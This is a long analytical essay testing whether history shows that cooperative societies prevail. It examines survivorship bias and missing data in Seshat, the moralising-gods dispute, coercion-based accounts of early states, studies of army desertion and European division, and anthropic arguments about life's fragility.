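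The stronger doubt is that iron and horses changed more than warfare. Iron also made better farm tools. Horses carry messages and supplies as well as warriors, and a ruler whose orders travel faster can hold more land even in peacetime. Iron and cavalry spread so closely together that Turchin and colleagues could not separate their effects. Some societies also had to work hard for their cavalry, as China did to secure enough horses. A disorganised state could not have managed this, which revives part of Galor's point. There is good evidence that iron and horses together led to larger states, but only indirect evidence that they did so by destroying less cooperative ones.

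### The polities that are still missing

Galor's remaining objection is survivorship bias. He writes that the historical record favours societies that prevailed and so includes too few cases where war led to collapse.

This criticism of Seshat's design is partly mistaken. An area stays in the sample after its polity falls, so if small kingdoms replace an empire, the analysis counts the drop in scale in the next century. Turchin and colleagues discuss the Hittite state and New Kingdom Egypt, which both grew after chariots spread and shrank or disappeared in the crisis at the end of the Bronze Age. If war had usually led to collapse, the estimated effect of military technology would have been lower or even negative.

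Many polities are also missing because the researchers record only whoever held an area at each century mark. A polity that lasted 40 years therefore has a 40 per cent chance of appearing. If lifespans follow the exponential pattern that Arbesman found, with an average of 220 years, about a fifth of polities would fall between the marks. With an average of 50 years, 57 per cent would. Small polities that failed quickly are therefore the most likely to be missing.

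Sampling by location is also more likely to include large polities than small ones. A researcher who follows a single spot in a country that one kingdom dominates will usually record that kingdom and miss the small principalities around it. The Roman Empire appears in Seshat through Latium, the Konya Plain and Upper Egypt, while a tribe that Rome wiped out may not appear at all.

For prehistoric times, the unit is often an archaeological culture, meaning people who made similar pots, tools and houses. Hundreds of villages could be founded and destroyed within one culture without leaving a trace in the data. Most of the half a million polities that Carneiro estimated for 1500 BC were villages like these. Turchin and colleagues estimated missing values for the possible causes but not for the complexity scores they were trying to explain, so a century drops out if nobody knows the size of the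 local polity. They also ask for much fuller coverage of Africa and the Americas, and for hierarchical fishing societies, such as those of North America's north-west coast, to be added.

These gaps could make cooperation look less useful than it was if the missing polities were mostly quarrelsome, or more useful if they were mostly cooperative.

Even with the gaps filled, the analysis would show only whether the polity that held an area was larger than the one a century before, not which polities ended. The result is the same whether a loyal people conquered a divided one, a divided people with better horses conquered a loyal one, or two royal families married. Turchin and colleagues write that competition "weeds out" badly organised and uncooperative polities. To test that, they would need to compare the rates at which cooperative and uncooperative polities ended, which requires a measure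 of cooperation.

### Moralising gods

Many facts are missing even for polities in the database, and one famous dispute, over the Big Gods hypothesis, depended entirely on how the researchers handled the gaps. The hypothesis is a version of the argument from history. It holds that people who believe in gods who watch them and punish wrongdoing can cooperate with strangers, so societies with such beliefs could grow larger than others.

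In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and other members of the Seshat team published a paper in *Nature* testing the hypothesis that belief in moralising gods helped societies grow large. In their data, such gods appeared only after a society had reached about a million people, so they concluded that the belief could not have made it large.

In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (*Nature*, 2021), Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the Seshat entries on moralising gods were blank. Most of the blanks were for smaller populations, and the Seshat team had counted them as evidence that such gods were absent. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known entries, or filled the blanks by standard statistical methods, the result reversed and moralising gods came before the growth in complexity. The Seshat team retracted its original paper.

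A hypothetical case shows how much missing data can matter. Suppose moralising gods are nearly as common in small societies as in large ones, but few small societies left any record of their beliefs.

| | Small societies | Large societies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of societies | 100 | 100 |
| Had moralising gods | 40 | 50 |
| Left a record of their beliefs | 20 | 90 |
| Left a record of moralising gods | 8 | 45 |
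| Share with such gods if blanks count as "no" | 8% | 45% |
| Share with such gods if blanks are left out | 40% | 50% |

Counting blanks as "no" makes it look as if large societies invented moralising gods. Leaving the blanks out gives the right answer here, but only because the 20 small societies with records were typical of all 100. If the small societies that wrote things down were the ones with priests and scriptures, leaving out the rest would make moralising gods look too common among them. With 80 blanks, anywhere from 8 to 88 of the 100 small societies could have had moralising gods.

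Dating beliefs is also a problem, because a first record shows only that a belief existed by that date, and people may have held it for centuries before anyone wrote it down. In many places the earliest written account of local religion came from outsiders. Beheim and colleagues separated the areas where the first record of moralising gods came through imperial conquest or missionaries from those where it did not.

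The Seshat team later published a corrected and extended analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, which used a larger database and reported that the main findings had not changed significantly. In the 2022 study of social complexity, belief in supernatural punishment also had no reliable effect on later growth. Both results rest on better data than the retracted paper used. The original claim may well be correct, although the evidence in that paper could not have established it.

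Turchin and colleagues handled most missing values much more carefully in 2022. They made 20 copies of the database, filled the blanks in each with plausible values drawn from better-documented societies, and checked that the results held across all of them. For military technology, however, they counted each of the 46 items as absent unless there was evidence that people had used it, because they were interested in whether a society used a weapon, not whether it knew of it. The same rule caused the trouble over moralising gods, and the risk is the same here. A small polity that left few remains will seem poorly armed, and as states grow and leave more behind, their military score can rise even if their weapons stay the same.

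The doubtful rule affects the measure of iron and cavalry much less, because its dates come from separate maps of how the two spread. This measure also gave by far the strongest result, so the main finding does not depend on the rule, though the smaller effect of military technology in general might.

### Galor's explanation by climate and crops

Galor proposes that farming in different environments first gave some peoples habits that support cooperation. Patience and restraint spread where crops yielded many calories, because families who could wait for a harvest did well. Families who feared losses survived more often where dangerous weather affected whole regions and people could not rely on neighbouring districts for help. Where farming began early, families benefited from investing in their children's skills. In his account, war later strengthened cooperation among peoples who already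 had these habits and broke up those who did not.

Galor's theory addresses why similar wars unified some regions and broke up others, a question Turchin's theory leaves open. It also has an advantage over theories that start from institutions, because people did not choose their climate. But Galor's objections to Turchin also apply to his own theory. Patience and fear of loss are not cooperation, and a patient people could use its foresight to rob its neighbours, so Galor has no direct measure of cooperation either.

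His survivorship problem is probably worse than Seshat's, because Seshat at least includes states that fell. Part of his evidence is that people alive today, including the children of migrants, differ in their fear of loss according to how volatile the climate was where their ancestors lived. These people descend from families and peoples who lasted. In his account, families with the wrong attitudes were more likely to disappear, but nobody recorded how common each attitude was before those families disappeared.

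Galor writes that the effect of war on cooperation will remain elusive until someone maps how cooperative societies were beforehand, but he does not supply that map. Without it, his theory is hard to refute, because whether a people united under attack or fell apart, one can say afterwards that it had or lacked the foundations for cooperation. The farming results in Seshat fit both his theory and Turchin's, since high yields could favour large states either by making people patient or just by feeding more soldiers.

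For a real test, researchers would measure growing conditions in each Seshat area and check whether the arrival of cavalry enlarged states more where those conditions should have encouraged patience. They could try this without new excavations because Seshat already has yield estimates.

### Historians and the Incas

Historians are best placed to find mistakes in a database like Seshat, but few of them use it. Scheidel (2026), a historian of the ancient world, reviews Turchin's book in *Toward a New Universal History*. He focuses on why his colleagues ignore such work, not on the book's substance. He looked up the 20 most recent works citing each of several of Turchin's books. Only one of the 20 citing the 2003 book that launched the field was on a historical subject, the Byzantine Empire. None of those citing another of the books was conventional history.

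Scheidel once tried to bring Turchin's research to historians himself. As an editor of an ancient history journal, he commissioned a survey that gave it plenty of space. The survey has been cited 16 times since 2018, but nine of those citations came from its own authors, from Turchin and his collaborators, or from *Cliodynamics*, a journal devoted to this kind of research. Scheidel blames both sides. Many historians think that each society is unique, or that such comparisons are not part of their profession, while Turchin's circle writes technical papers for scientists and popular books for everyone else. The book reports that a single combined measure captures 79 per cent of the variation in complexity among 536 polities. Scheidel suspects that most historians would think such a finding impossible, and that few will ever hear of it.

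*Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) surveyed 127 works in cliodynamics and found that Turchin was an author of more than a third and that about 30 per cent engaged with Seshat. When so many results rest on one database, a single coding decision can affect all of them, as it did with the moralising gods. Turchin has answered the complaint that history is too unpredictable for such methods by comparing people to molecules, whose individual movements are chaotic although a gas as a whole obeys the laws of thermodynamics. This is a fair defence of looking for patterns, but a physicist can measure the gas, whereas a historical database depends on what somebody happened to record.

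Scheidel's one specific criticism concerns the Incas. They built the only very large empire in the Americas before Columbus, without iron weapons or cavalry. Turchin and colleagues suggest that llamas, which carried goods in the Andes, helped make this possible. The Aztecs, who had to move their armies and supplies on foot, controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. Scheidel replies that llamas do little to explain such a large and varied empire, and he thinks the 2022 paper glossed over the problem.

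The Incas are a single exception and do not refute a statistical pattern, but they are a better test than another empire on the edge of the steppe because they developed independently of Eurasia. Llamas can carry freight but not warriors, so if llamas mattered, they helped by moving supplies. That would strengthen the suspicion that horses enlarged states partly by making them easier to supply and govern, whether or not war destroyed those states' less cooperative neighbours.

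## Cooperation, coercion or size: what the winners had

The Incas built their empire without iron or cavalry, but they compelled their subjects to work by taxing them in labour. Most large states had many people, good land, effective weapons and the means to enforce obedience all at once, and any of these could explain their success. To support the third premise of the argument from history, that societies lasted or spread because they cooperated, researchers need cases in which societies had some of these traits without the others.

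### Grain and captives

The political scientist James Scott thought force explained the earliest states better than consent did. In *Against the Grain* (2017), he points out that people in Mesopotamia had crops and settled villages more than four thousand years before the first small, walled, tax-collecting states appeared there around 3100 BC. If farmers had wanted a government to help them work together, they would probably have formed one sooner.

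Scott argues that a family with enough to eat has little reason to grow more, so a ruler who wanted a surplus had to make people produce it and stop them from leaving. Grain suited this purpose because it ripens above ground and all at once, so an official can estimate the harvest, cart away a share and store it. Farmers can leave cassava in the ground for up to two years, and a tax collector who wants it has to dig it up root by root. In his 2011 lectures, Scott remarks that there are no cassava, sweet potato or banana kingdoms in the historical record, though he considers the Incas, who ate potatoes as well as grain, a partial exception.

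Rulers also needed people. Scott argues that Mesopotamian states fought mainly to take captives and settle them near the capital. Around 3000 BC the city of Uruk had perhaps 40,000 to 45,000 inhabitants, and as many as 9,000 women worked in its state workshops, making cloth that the elite traded for copper. Much later, a "house of prisoners" there supplied small gangs of captives to temples and officers, and moved them often to prevent revolts. The code of Hammurabi punished anyone who helped a slave escape.

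Scott acknowledges that most specialists think slavery played only a minor part in this economy, but he disagrees. The textile workers may have included debtors and widows as well as captives. The house of prisoners dates from about 1805 BC, more than a thousand years after the first states, and Scott doubts we can learn much about how states began from such late records. Alex Sager (2017), a philosopher who reviewed the book favourably, objects that Scott ignores the good that states do and says little about the drawbacks of living outside them.

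Scott points out that a state that crowds people, grain and scribes together leaves rubble and long tax lists, while people in scattered villages leave very little. Because of this survivorship bias, historians would know the early states best even if scattered societies had lasted longer. Scott estimates that states governed a negligible share of the world's 25 million people in 2000 BC and did not dominate the world until about AD 1500. Many early states were also short-lived. The highly regimented Third Dynasty of Ur lasted barely a century, and China's Qin dynasty lasted fifteen years. Coercive states look like the winners of ancient history partly because we look back from a time when states cover the globe.

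### Kemp's Goliaths

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, extends this argument to the whole world in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls large states "Goliaths", meaning collections of hierarchies (master over slave, men over women, rich over poor) that rest on violence. In an interview on The Great Simplification podcast (2025), he names three conditions that let them form: food that people can easily see, steal and store; weapons that a small group can monopolise, such as bronze swords; and "caged land", which people cannot easily leave, much like Carneiro's Peruvian valleys.

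Kemp's evidence consists mainly of comparisons. People in New Guinea took up farming about as early as the Egyptians did, but they grew bananas, yams and taro, which do not keep. They never formed a state, even after the sweet potato greatly increased their population from the seventeenth century. The Chumash, foragers in California, seem to have been fairly equal until they built ocean-going canoes. They then raided other peoples along the coast and developed a hierarchy with slaves.

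He also describes societies that farmed or built cities without obvious rulers. Mohenjo-daro, in what is now Pakistan, may have had 40,000 people. At Teotihuacan in Mexico, a period of human sacrifice seems to have ended in a revolt, after which people lived in houses of surprisingly equal size. So a city could be run without domination, but because nobody has a complete list of such cities, we don't know how long they usually lasted.

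Kemp's own list of states cannot fill that gap. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) gives start and end dates for more than 440 states and defines a state as a set of central institutions that "coercively extract resources" from people in a territory and impose rules on them. Using the list to show that states depend on coercion would therefore be circular. Kemp also omitted city-states and dropped 30 other polities because their statehood or dates were too uncertain. The 30 include the Indus Valley Civilisation, to which Mohenjo-daro belonged, and the Venetian Empire, so the list lacks two of the best candidates for large-scale cooperation. He calls the dataset provisional and notes that some of its "ends" were only changes of dynasty.

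Using a survey of this kind, Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years and that of the largest states at 155, in a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes. Some of this gap may be an artefact. Every encyclopedia of empires includes the Qin, which lasted fifteen years, but hardly any would include an equally short-lived small kingdom. If such kingdoms are missing, the average lifespan of small states will come out too high. The gap is probably partly real, since Abramson found the same pattern in Europe with a fuller list. According to Peace Magazine (2026), Kemp is aware that 99.99 per cent of the people who lived in these millennia have left no trace in the historical record.

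Kemp also doubts that the end of a state was always bad for its people. The Tyee (2025), a Canadian news site, reports his claim that people ate better and grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell. This may be true, but it leaves out those who died. If plague and war killed many people, the survivors had more land each, and their skeletons would show a better diet but not the harm the collapse had done.

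### When the river moved

Scott and Kemp infer coercion from the conditions in which states arose, but the same conditions would often have suited willing cooperation. In *The Economic Origins of Government*, Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023) looked for a case where the two explanations predict different things. By 3000 BC southern Iraq was too dry to farm without river water. Around 2850 BC a surge of water, which they trace to heavy rain in Turkey and Syria, broke the river's natural banks, and part of the river moved to a new course.

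Farmers along the river's old course could leave or dig canals. A long canal needed the work of several lineages, or extended kin groups, which could not easily trust one another to do their share, so these farmers had a reason to want a government. Someone who only wanted to extract taxes would have done better to set one up where the river still ran, since dry land yields nothing to tax.

Allen and colleagues divided the region into 1,374 squares, each five kilometres across, and followed them through five periods between 3900 and 2700 BC. They compared the change in squares beside the abandoned stretch of river with the change in squares whose access to water stayed the same. They estimated that losing the river raised the share of squares belonging to a state by 14 percentage points. That would be the result if, for example, the share had risen from 5 to 24 per cent along the old course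 and from 5 to 10 per cent elsewhere.

| Outcome | Effect of the river moving away | Average in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Square belongs to a state | up 14 points | 6% |
| Square has a canal | up 12 points | 23% |
| Nearest city has a defensive wall | up 11 points | 14% |
| Temples, palaces and ziggurats in the nearest city | up 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Nearest city recorded tribute | doubled | 18% |

New states account for all of the first effect, and existing states did not expand into the area. Allen and colleagues also analysed 5,885 clay tablets, in which officials mentioned heads of lineages more often after the shift and began to use the word *lugal*, the title of the head of a ruling lineage. The researchers conclude that lineages formed governments by copying their own organisation on a larger scale and went on doing the work themselves.

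The archaeological record from so early a period has gaps. Allen and colleagues used surveys that tried to record every settlement in an area, checked that archaeologists had not searched harder where the river moved, and took their evidence on borders, canals, buildings and tablets from separate sources. These steps protect against missing cases much better than relying on a collection of famous ruins would.

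The results are strong evidence that a need for joint work helped create governments, but they do not show that the work was voluntary. A canal makes dry land valuable to a ruler, and whoever controls the canal can threaten to cut off the water. Scott suggests that city walls may have kept taxpayers in as well as enemies out, and we cannot tell from a tablet recording tribute whether the payer was willing. Uruk also had public buildings a thousand years before the river moved, so the study explains how governments multiplied better than how the first one began.

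Allen and colleagues accept that a government powerful enough to enforce an agreement can later use that power to exploit people. But they found that later rulers of Iraq, including those of the Babylonian and Assyrian empires, also provided more public works where rivers had moved away. Kemp similarly says settlements tend to start out fairly equal and become less so. A state could therefore form through cooperation and survive through coercion, or the reverse, so evidence about how it formed would not establish why it survived.

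### Rulers who had to bargain

In *Collective Action in the Formation of Premodern States* (2008), Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher scored 30 states from around the world on features that the Seshat researchers did not measure. They asked whether each state provided public goods such as roads and food stores, whether its officials heard complaints and punished corruption, and whether anyone could restrain or remove the ruler.

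They took their theory from the political scientist Margaret Levi. A ruler who lives on taxes has to bargain with taxpayers, because they can cheat, flee or rebel. A ruler with private wealth has much less need to bargain. As the theory predicts, states that depended on their taxpayers scored much higher for good government, and a gap that large would arise by chance about once in ten thousand tries. The better-governed states also had more commerce and fewer tax revolts and succession crises.

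These scores are the closest thing to a direct measure of cooperation in large premodern states. If cooperation helped states last, the high scorers should have lasted longer. In *Moral Collapse and State Failure* (2020), Blanton and colleagues report that well-governed states kept their main policies for an average of 166 years and more authoritarian states kept theirs for 152, which is not a significant difference.

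However, this comparison could have detected only a very large effect. If the lifespans of these states varied as much as those of Arbesman's ancient empires, the averages of two groups of about fifteen would have to differ by more than a century to safely rule out chance. A real advantage of fifty years would usually have gone unnoticed. The sample is also probably incomplete, because researchers can score a state's courts and granaries only if it lasted long enough to leave records of them.

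Blanton and colleagues did find a difference in how states fell. Among the 19 whose decline was clearly either major or minor, most well-governed states suffered a major collapse, in which population, farming and trade shrank across the territory, while most authoritarian states had a minor one. The researchers suggest that good government had tied people together through roads, markets and dealings across ethnic and religious lines, so more broke down when it failed. In their view, peasants who had received little from their ruler had less to lose.

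If this is right, later societies may have inherited less from cooperative states than we would expect from the number of such states, because institutions are probably less likely to pass to a successor after a severe collapse.

Blanton and colleagues attribute the worst collapses to rulers who broke faith with their taxpayers. The Mughal emperor Akbar had brought Hindus into government and protected all religions. Aurangzeb, who began to abandon this policy in the 1650s, taxed Hindus more heavily than Muslims, and revolts and falling harvests followed. But this explanation is too flexible, because a historian who knows that a state fell can nearly always find a bad ruler somewhere in its last two centuries. Blanton and colleagues write that China's Ming emperors were losing interest in their duties by soon after 1400, yet the dynasty lasted until 1644. They date the decline of Venice's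 principles from about 1600, but the republic survived until 1797.

Blanton and colleagues give the Roman Empire of the first two centuries AD a high score because it built roads, policed its capital and expected emperors to live modestly. Scott cites an estimate that slaves made up between a quarter and a third of the population of Rome and Italy under Augustus. Blanton and colleagues accuse writers like Scott of ignoring the evidence for good government, but the two descriptions of Rome can both be true. Citizens could bargain with the emperor while slaves worked under threat of whipping, and both contributed to the empire's wealth.

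### Who deserts

Cooperation is easier to see in war than in taxation, because a soldier who stays in the line takes a risk for the others, and one who runs away while they hold it is a free rider. The political scientist Jason Lyall asked in *Divided Armies* (2020) whether armies fight worse when their states treat some ethnic groups as inferior.

His measure, the military inequality coefficient, multiplies each group's share of the army by a score for how the state treated that group before the war: 0 for full citizens, 0.5 for people it discriminated against and 1 for people it repressed with violence. He then adds up the results. If 60 per cent of an army's soldiers come from a favoured group, 30 per cent from one that suffers discrimination and 10 per cent from a repressed one, the coefficient is

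(0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.25

Lyall found that armies with higher coefficients of military inequality tended to lose more men for each enemy they killed. They also suffered more mass desertion and defection, and their commanders more often posted troops behind the line to shoot men who retreated. Galor suspected that war mainly rewarded unity within a ruling coalition, but Lyall's evidence indicates that the loyalty of ordinary soldiers mattered too.

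Much of the book's value comes from its list of wars. The Correlates of War project, the usual source, omits many of the African and Asian states that European empires conquered, so Lyall and his assistants built a new list of 250 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. It covers the Khanate of Kokand, which Russia conquered, and the Mahdist state in Sudan, which British and Egyptian forces destroyed. Earlier studies of what wins battles therefore tended to leave out the armies that lost most completely.

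The Mahdist state also shows how hard it is to isolate one cause. It had beaten Egyptian and British-led forces in the 1880s. Its second ruler, the Khalifa, then favoured his own people over others, which Lyall argues weakened the army. At Omdurman in 1898 the army lost more than 10,000 men, while its opponents lost fewer than 50. But its opponents had machine guns, which would have killed soldiers in a united army too. Lyall bases his argument on the pattern across many wars, where he could account for such differences.

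He chose to study how well armies fought instead of who won, because a large state can fight badly and still win. Suppose one side has 10,000 soldiers, of whom 5 per cent desert, and the other has 20,000, of whom 30 per cent desert. The first has 9,500 left and the second 14,000. In the Second World War the Red Army used blocking detachments and suffered far heavier losses than the Germans, but still took Berlin. Scott similarly argues that in the ancient world the state with the most people usually beat its smaller rivals, and that capturing people was a quick way to increase its population. So even if cooperation improved every army that had it, most of the winning states could still be big, coercive ones.

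Lyall's coefficient measures treatment before the war, so defeat cannot have caused the inequality. Hindsight bias is harder to rule out, because historians may search more closely for grievances in an army they know fell apart. His result is still the best evidence that something close to cooperation helps states in war, but it does not show that more equal states outlived others.

### Europe without an empire

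Even if cooperation and size both help a state, a region may do better by staying divided. Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that this was Europe's great advantage. The Roman Empire at its height ruled about four fifths of Europe's people, and no state has come close since, whereas China reunited again and again. Europe's kings had to compete with one another and bargain with nobles, towns and the Church, and no single ruler could shut down trade or new ideas across the whole continent. In his view, this eventually made modern economic growth possible.

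Scheidel tests whether an empire could easily have returned to Europe by examining the occasions when this might have happened, including those under Charlemagne, the Habsburg emperor Charles V and Napoleon. He asks how much of the past would have to change for each attempt to succeed, and finds that small changes would not have been enough. The method is careful, but his judgement of what was plausible still draws on knowing the outcome.

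The larger difficulty is that modern growth began only once, so Scheidel's comparison has a single success to explain. India also fits his theory poorly. Scott notes that over some 2,800 years the northern two thirds of the subcontinent produced only two moderately long-lived kingdoms that spanned the region, separated by long periods of petty states. India's states also competed, but industrial growth did not begin there, so division cannot have been sufficient for Europe's success, though it may have been necessary.

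Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, asked whether geography alone could have kept Europe divided. They simulated a map of small cells, each starting as an independent polity, and had the polities fight. Richer land made conquest easier, and mountains and other difficult terrain made it harder. A dominant state tended to emerge in China, while Europe stayed divided. Either terrain or northern China's large area of productive land was enough to produce this result. The simulation fits Africa and the Americas less well.

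The model has no term for cooperation. Its polities have no laws, customs or loyalties, yet it still roughly reproduces the pattern of a united China and a divided Europe. Loyalty may still have made a difference in real wars, but that contrast is not by itself evidence of how well either people cooperated.

Turchin draws a different lesson from rivalry. In the subtitle of *Ultrasociety* (2015), he credits ten thousand years of war with making humans "the greatest cooperators on Earth". On this reading, rivalry between Europe's states forced cooperation inside them, through the same process that had earlier produced the great empires.

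### Whose cooperation?

Scheidel can cite Europe's history to argue for the benefits of political division, and Turchin can cite it to show why people cooperate. The two arguments are compatible because Scheidel is describing relations between states and Turchin is describing relations within them. Writers who don't specify which level they mean can draw almost any moral from the same events.

| Level | What happened in Europe | Moral a writer could draw |
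|---|---|---|
| People within a state | Taxpayers paid for armies and often bargained over the price | Cooperation wins |
| States within Europe | Rulers fought, and nobody united the continent | Rivalry wins |
| Europe and other continents | European states conquered much of the world | Force wins |

Cooperation at one level can harm people at another. Suppose that four kings each rule 100 families, and every family produces 10 a year. While the kings compete for subjects, they can tax each family only 2, because families would leave a king who took more. The kings then agree to return one another's runaways and raise the tax to 5. Each king's income rises from 200 to 500, and each family keeps 5 instead of 8. A king who broke the agreement, cut his tax to 4 and drew in half of his neighbours' families would collect 1,000, so the kings who keep it give up a gain for one another's benefit.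 They are cooperating with one another to coerce everyone else. This is also what Kemp means by caged land, except that a treaty confines the families.

Cooperation benefits other members of one's group, so whether a society counts as cooperative depends on which group is meant. The Roman Empire was fairly cooperative if the group is its citizens, but it looks far more coercive if the group includes slaves. A defender of the argument from history could choose whichever group makes the winner look cooperative, and a critic could choose one that makes it look coercive. To avoid this, a researcher would have to name the group and the kind of success before looking at the outcome.

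On Turchin's reading, rivalry between states forces cooperation inside them, so states with strong rivals nearby should score higher on a measure like Blanton and Fargher's than empires that had united their region. The high scorers on that measure include Venice, which had many rivals, but also Ming China and Mughal India, which each governed most of their region. Turchin could answer that the Ming faced dangerous enemies on the steppe, and Seshat's records of neighbouring powers might show whether the higher-scoring states were under greater threat.

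## The history of life and the single planet we can observe

Some writers extend the argument from history back to the origin of life. They say cooperation has been succeeding for about four billion years, because molecules combined into cells, cells into bodies and insects into colonies long before people combined into states. In *Nonzero*, Wright treats these steps as an earlier part of the trend that led to modern societies. But all the evidence comes from one planet, and if the early steps had failed here, nobody would exist to observe the result.

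### How small units joined into larger ones

John Maynard Smith, who devised the haystack model, and Eörs Szathmáry called these steps the major transitions in evolution. In each one, units that used to reproduce separately came to reproduce as parts of something larger. A cell copies all the genes on its chromosomes together, so each gene's future depends on the whole cell. Most cells in an animal support the few that become eggs or sperm, then die with the animal. Most worker ants raise the queen's young instead of their own. These all count as cooperation because each unit gives up some of its own reproduction in a way that benefits the rest of its group.

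Each step also created an opening for free riders. Rönn (2024), in *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, matches the main threats with whatever kept them in check:

| Larger unit | Threat from within | What kept it in check |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of RNA molecules | Short strands that copy faster than useful long ones | Membranes that enclosed the long strands |
| Genomes | Genes that insert themselves elsewhere and disrupt the organism | Other genes that suppress them |
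| Bodies | Cancer cells | Controls on when cells divide and die |
| Insect colonies | Members that compete for the same resources | Inherited behaviour that makes workers help their kin |

In a shared pool of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, the strands that copy fastest can be as short as 218 units, too short to carry useful instructions. Rönn suggests that fatty membranes gave longer strands a refuge, and that these strands then helped make proteins that strengthened the membrane. The two imaginary villages had the same advantage when nobody moved between them.

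The transitions are good evidence that natural selection can build cooperation on an enormous scale, but a poor guide to human societies. The cells of a body are genetically almost identical, so relatedness in Hamilton's rule is close to 1, and helping spreads whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Citizens of a state are mostly strangers. Several of the checks in the table also resemble policing more than goodwill.

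The larger units also did not replace the smaller ones. Bacteria still live almost everywhere, including inside larger organisms. Darwin's cooperative tribe drove out its rivals, whereas animals mostly added a new way of living to those that already existed. The table includes only transitions that succeeded. Nobody knows how often cells began to form bodies and failed, or how many planets never got past short strands of RNA.

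### Ten billion sealed rooms

Rönn accepts that cooperation runs through the whole history of life on Earth, but he objects that Earth is a single case and that we could only have found ourselves on a planet where cooperation had succeeded. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. It is more severe than the bias in Wald's sample of bombers, because Wald at least knew how many planes had set out.

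He illustrates this with ten billion sealed rooms, each containing an ecosystem whose inhabitants know nothing of the other rooms. In every generation, a "kamikaze gene" appears in one room in six. Its carriers consume so aggressively that they do well for a while, then exhaust the room's resources, and everything in it dies. (Rönn writes that a sixth of the population has the gene, but his figures work only if it ruins a sixth of the rooms.) The average number of rooms left after n generations is

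rooms left = 10,000,000,000 × (5/6)ⁿ

| Generations | Rooms with life |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 billion |
| 50 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 121 |
| 126 | 1 |

The people in the last room have had 126 generations without a disaster, so all their evidence suggests that their world is stable. Yet their chance of lasting another ten generations is 16 per cent, the same as every room had at the start. Rönn concludes that we cannot learn from Earth's history alone whether life is resilient or has merely been lucky. He uses the name Fragility of Life Hypothesis for the possibility that natural selection tends to produce the means of life's destruction.

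Rönn's evidence begins with species that seem to have destroyed themselves. The ecologists Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams showed in a mathematical model that prey can become so good at avoiding predators that they spend too little time feeding or breeding, and die out. The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* forms colonies when starving, and according to Rönn, free riders can evolve in them and take resources until the colony collapses. Other bacteria change the acidity of their surroundings until they can no longer live there.

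Each of these cases involves one species, so Rönn also discusses mass extinctions. About 2.4 billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive. Early land plants may have helped cause an ice age by reducing the carbon dioxide in the air, and larger plants may later have washed so much soil into the sea that algae used up its oxygen. He describes most of these explanations as hypotheses. The same events support the opposite conclusion about as well, because life survived all of them and animals now depend on oxygen.

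Rönn conceded much of this when a reader asked for the best argument against him. He said that if life is diverse enough, it is difficult for a self-destroying mutant to kill everything, and that standard equations for competing species suggest whatever remains will settle into a new balance. The rooms leave out this kind of recovery. Suppose each room had ten valleys, each with an independent one-in-six chance of ruin per generation, and survivors could resettle the ruined valleys before the next generation. A room would die only if all ten valleys failed together. The chance of that is about one in 60 million per generation, or about two in a million over 126 generations.

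That calculation assumes that disasters in different valleys are independent. But oxygen from cyanobacteria spread through the whole atmosphere, so its effects were not confined to one valley. Life's fragility therefore depends on how often a single lineage can do harm everywhere at once.

Rönn sees another hint in the absence of any sign of life elsewhere. A civilisation that spread from star to star could cross the galaxy in a few million years, so if many planets had started out like Earth, we might expect to have noticed one. But we would also see no signs if life hardly ever began, or if cells rarely combined into complex organisms, so their absence gives little support to self-destruction in particular. Rönn says he does not know whether the hypothesis is true.

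### The anthropic shadow

Survivorship bias also affects estimates of the risk of natural disasters. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that the record of past disasters makes the deadliest kinds look rarer than they are. The title refers to the disasters we can't find in our past because they would have left nobody to observe them.

Ćirković and colleagues consider a giant volcanic eruption that has a one-in-two chance of happening in each million years and that people would have a one-in-ten chance of surviving. Of 200 planets facing this risk, about 100 would have an eruption, and people would survive on ten of those. People would also be alive on the 100 planets without an eruption. Only ten of the 110 inhabited planets would have an eruption in their past, so their inhabitants would put the risk at one in eleven, when it was really one in two, or 5.5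 times higher. The error is larger for deadlier events, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to kill everyone, the historical record should give us no confidence at all.

Craters on the Moon could in principle correct the record of asteroid strikes, because they remain whether or not anyone survives there. But scientists cannot yet date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual period about four billion years ago.

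Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), had already estimated one risk without relying on Earth's survival. They considered cosmic disasters that would destroy planets and prevent new ones from forming. If these were frequent, most planets that lasted long enough to have observers would have formed early in the universe's history. Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, and from this they calculated that such disasters probably happen less than once in 2.5 billion years on average. No similar clue is available for the risk that life will destroy itself.

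The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks the worry is mistaken. He accepts that, among planets where life survived, past eruptions will be rarer than the true risk implies. But life's survival is also evidence against frequent, deadly eruptions, because they would make a long history without a fatal one extraordinarily unlikely.

Suppose a planet has had ten eruptions in 110 periods, none of them fatal, and that any eruption has a 90 per cent chance of being fatal. We can compare two possible eruption rates, one in every two periods and one in every eleven, by calculating how probable the evidence is under each.

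| Evidence | Rate that it favours | How many times more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 110 periods | 1 in 11 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Ten eruptions happened, given that life survived | 1 in 2 | 840,000 |
| Both facts together | 1 in 11 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

The evidence as a whole overwhelmingly favours the rate that the record shows. Someone who looked only at the second row would conclude that the risk is much higher.

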